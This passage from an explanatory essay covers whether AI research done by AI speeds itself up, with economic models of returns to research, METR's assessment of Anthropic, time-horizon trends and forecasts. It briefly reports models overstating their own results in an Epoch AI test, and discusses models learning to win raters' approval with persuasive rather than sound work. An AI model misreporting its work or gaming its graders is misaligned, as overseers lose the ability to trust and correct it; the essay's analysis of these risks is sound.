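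Communication limits copies too. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for eight members, 4,950 for a hundred and about 500 billion for a million. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks gave this as one of two main reasons why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The other was that experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers. Copies largely avoid this delay, because a new one can read the project's records in minutes, but they still have to keep up with each other's work.

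*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured part of this overhead by having teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. The experiment compared the teams' token use but not the quality of what they built, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size.

Human organisations limit communication by dividing into departments and small groups. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which close communication spread good solutions quickly but ended the search for better ones too early, while separate subgroups preserved a variety of ideas. Their own ten teams of ten worked for much the same reason. Copies may be able to manage larger groups than people can, because they read faster, but nobody has shown this for thousands of agents. Genewein and colleagues' standard for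 superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, while these experiments used at most a hundred agents for twelve hours.

Sotala argued that copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts of interest found in organisations. Companies spend a lot on contracts, bonuses and supervision to control these conflicts, so avoiding them may be the copies' clearest advantage over employees. But copies won't necessarily have the same goal. If a developer rewards each agent for its own results, an agent may do better by keeping a discovery to itself.

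Agreement also makes mistakes harder to catch. Companies hire outside auditors, and scientists try to refute their rivals, because someone with a different background or interest is more likely to notice a mistake. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' study, models that graded other models' answers were too generous to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they made some of the same mistakes. The problem would presumably be worse when a copy audits another copy.

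A research field has a variety of views partly because its members grew up, studied and worked in different places. A developer could create some of that variety by training several different models, but training each one is expensive, and models with different weights can't simply average what they learn.

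## 2024 to 2026: Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

A large group of AI copies could work on designing better AI systems. I. J. Good expected this feedback loop to cause an intelligence explosion, but it speeds up only if the machines' capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further. Economists have recently estimated both, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI already does.

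### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson give an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers make AI software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, so progress is speeding up. The pace stays the same when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

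The general version uses two quantities. Software efficiency, *S*, is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and *E* is the research effort. In the standard economic model, *S* grows at a percentage rate of

*k* × *E*^λ / *S*^β,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves whenever the software becomes four times as efficient, unless researchers put in more effort.

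Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Solomonoff's equations had no β, so growth in his model always sped up.

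If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.3 and β is still 0.5, *r* is 0.6 and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^−0.2, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
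| Time for the eleventh doubling | 2 weeks | 1 month | 4 months |
| Doublings in the first year | 23.5 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Doublings in the second year | Infinite after 15 months | 12 | 3.6 |

A loop that is slowing down can still achieve a lot, since 7.4 doublings make the software about 170 times as efficient. The size of the effect also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work in their examples, which sets λ at 1. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last if *r* is 0.7, and 37% less time if *r* is 3.

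The infinity is not real, because fixed hardware must limit what software can do, and *r* has to fall as the software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is just above the human level. They estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while developers in early 2025 were using almost 10²⁶ to train a leading model. On those figures, training as efficient as human learning would need about a hundredth of the computing.

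### Estimates of *r* from history

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *E*^λ and *S*^β must grow at the same rate. So *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and researchers can estimate it from past data.

Falling research productivity does not by itself put *r* below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in the American economy halves about every thirteen years, and they are the source of the eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites. But while the effort going into chips rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* about 5. At that value, progress would have accelerated strongly if chips could have done the research themselves, even though ideas for better chips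 became far harder to find.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for software, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a very rough estimate that divides a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the 7% yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson think that most of these figures leave out improvements made after pre-training, as well as new abilities that do not show up as efficiency. Accounting for each omission might double *r*, so their best guess is between 1 and 4.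 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

Most of these estimates are above 1, but several are above it by less than their margin of error. Researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, so all the estimates may attribute to extra people some progress that came from extra chips.

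### Whether experiments need more computing

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. A million AIs doing this research and sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

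Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers and computing can substitute for each other. If they can, more AI researchers would make up for a fixed supply of chips. If the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, adding one without the other soon stops helping.

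Using a basic model, they found that researchers can replace computing power, but they found the opposite with a second model that accounts for the growing size of the leading systems. The answer depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more and more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test ideas on something close to the best current model, each experiment needs more computing power as the best model grows.

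Eth and Davidson favour the first view. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AIs doing the research, with plenty of time to think, could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little training. But Eth and Davidson concede that tests on small models may become uninformative as the gap in size between them and the leading models grows.

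Developers also can't use the same gain in efficiency twice. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of the old size, or the same number on models that would previously have needed twice the computing. They face a similar choice in the final training run, which can take months, between finishing sooner and training a better model.

A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

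### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All this concerns fully automated AI research, which no company has yet achieved. The most detailed study of how much AI helps now is by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

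The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

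*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Anthropic had concluded more cautiously in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The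 two conclusions therefore differed less than their wording suggested.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training computing. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
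2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for its current size is about tenfold.

In other words, it is as if each Anthropic researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Such reports deserve some suspicion. When Anthropic employees reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Cotra's calculation does not rely on staff reports, but its second step assumes an answer to the question that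 Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development AI leads, and proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies publish this share regularly. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If the work Claude led used to take 26% of the researchers' time, doing it instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast, by the speed-up formula. Most of a twofold gain would then have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

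### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons used to double about every seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks; in March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

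*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning once it took up a sizeable share of their budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

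Later that month, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing and data would suggest a slowdown.

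Both trends are what one would expect if AI were speeding up AI research, but better ideas from people and larger budgets could also produce them.

### How strong the loop is now

While people still do part of the research, a gain in efficiency raises research effort less than proportionally. Suppose a 1% rise in *S* raises *E* by *q*%, where *q* is below 1 under partial automation and equal to 1 under full automation. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ*q* − β), and the loop speeds up without further outside help only if *r* × *q* is above 1.

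Cunningham and colleagues estimated both numbers in September. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so they put *r* at 1. For *q*, they estimated that a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 0.065 points, and that each whole point had raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is a *q* of 0.59. For the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

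The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms are really improving. The table applies their other figures to several published estimates that they list.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Strength of the loop (*r* × *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (leading models) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |

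With the highest estimate, the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may have grown much faster than threefold this year, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Patel, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

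Ramez Naam, whose earlier argument about the difficulty of designing minds Branwen had disputed, was more sceptical. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) used the same model and concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Given Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other inputs, this implies that each point on the index adds only 1.5 to 3% to research productivity. Naam also argued that progress was not accelerating and that keeping up the pace took exponentially more resources. He still expected AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology.

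Naam's essay appeared on 27 September, before METR's assessment, METR's November figures on time horizons and OpenAI's loss record. At least for Anthropic, METR's assessment contradicts his claim that nothing was accelerating.

It also suggests that his estimate of AI's contribution to research was too low. If labour and experiments matter equally, a tenfold gain in labour is about a threefold gain in total research effort. That would be about 4% per point if the gain built up while Anthropic's models rose 30 points on the index, or about 12% if it built up over only ten points. Both figures are above the 1.5 to 3% that Naam's conclusion implies, but below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues say the loop needs.

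The loss record could change another of his inputs, the speed at which algorithms improve. But it may not raise *r*, because OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI labour over the same period. The later evidence weakens Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak, but it does not show that the loop can sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues thought the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger.

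### Research without people choosing the ideas

Models do much worse when they have to invent something themselves. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not match it.

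In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human projects that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample. The results also fit METR's finding, since a team can move much faster when people choose what to try and AI does the rest. But as long as people make those choices, their time limits how fast AI research can speed itself up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better software, which lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, only new AI abilities can make up for a shortage of people on the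 remaining ones, however many copies of the AI are running.

Some evidence suggests that this share is shrinking. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. However, choosing which project to pursue is harder than choosing the next step within it.

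### Uneven gains and scarce data

AI may also speed up some parts of AI development but not others. If two stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, and further work on that stage gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that look like a self-sustaining loop and then stall. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

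Training data could be one of the parts of AI research that do not speed up. Better algorithms and more chips don't help much if there is nothing new to learn from. Models can make their own data when a computer can check the answers, by trying problems and keeping the successful attempts. This works for mathematics, programming and much of AI research. In other fields, developers have to buy data from experts or collect it from the world, which can go only as fast as the people and events involved.

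Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Ho and colleagues that most past progress in algorithms made better use of the available data. If so, the loop would itself ease the shortage. If it doesn't, the most likely result is a narrow acceleration, in which models keep getting better at designing efficient algorithms while their skill at teaching, management or medicine improves at about the old pace. Such models might transform AI research without meeting any definition of superintelligence that requires superiority in virtually every field.

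### Work that people can't judge

Training by reward needs someone or something to score the work. AI research has an advantage here because developers can train a model and measure how well it predicts text or solves problems. But no quick test can show whether a five-year research plan is wise. When people score the work, a model can learn to produce whatever they rate highly. Once its work is too good for them to judge, their ratings no longer distinguish a sound plan from a merely persuasive one.

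AI judges can help if checking an argument is easier than inventing it, but they may miss the same errors as the model they are judging. The overstated reports in Epoch AI's test show that a developer can't accept a model's account of its own results without checking it.

Checking also takes time, even when people can do it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. To remove that bottleneck, a developer has to have AI do the reviewing too, or accept unchecked work.

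### Deliberate delay

Companies can also choose to slow down. In September, while METR's staff were working at Anthropic, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A much longer delay would probably need several companies or governments to agree.

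### What people expect

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, before any of these measurements. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported that 2,778 researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Roughly half of those asked about the feedback loop gave at least an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

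METR found a larger speed-up than even people who follow the subject closely had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind during the autumn. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, and he thinks the same strengths suit AI research even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, so patiently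 trying many ideas is more useful to them. Epoch AI's October test counts against this, because its goal was well defined and the models still fell far short.

Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to lean towards the faster predictions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

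Naam acknowledges this record and says he could be the next to underestimate AI. But forecasts of test scores and company revenue are weak evidence about *r*, and a trend can beat every prediction for years before it slows. Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures on AI-led research. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In that case, *q* would be close to 1, and whether progress kept accelerating on the same chips would depend on *r*.
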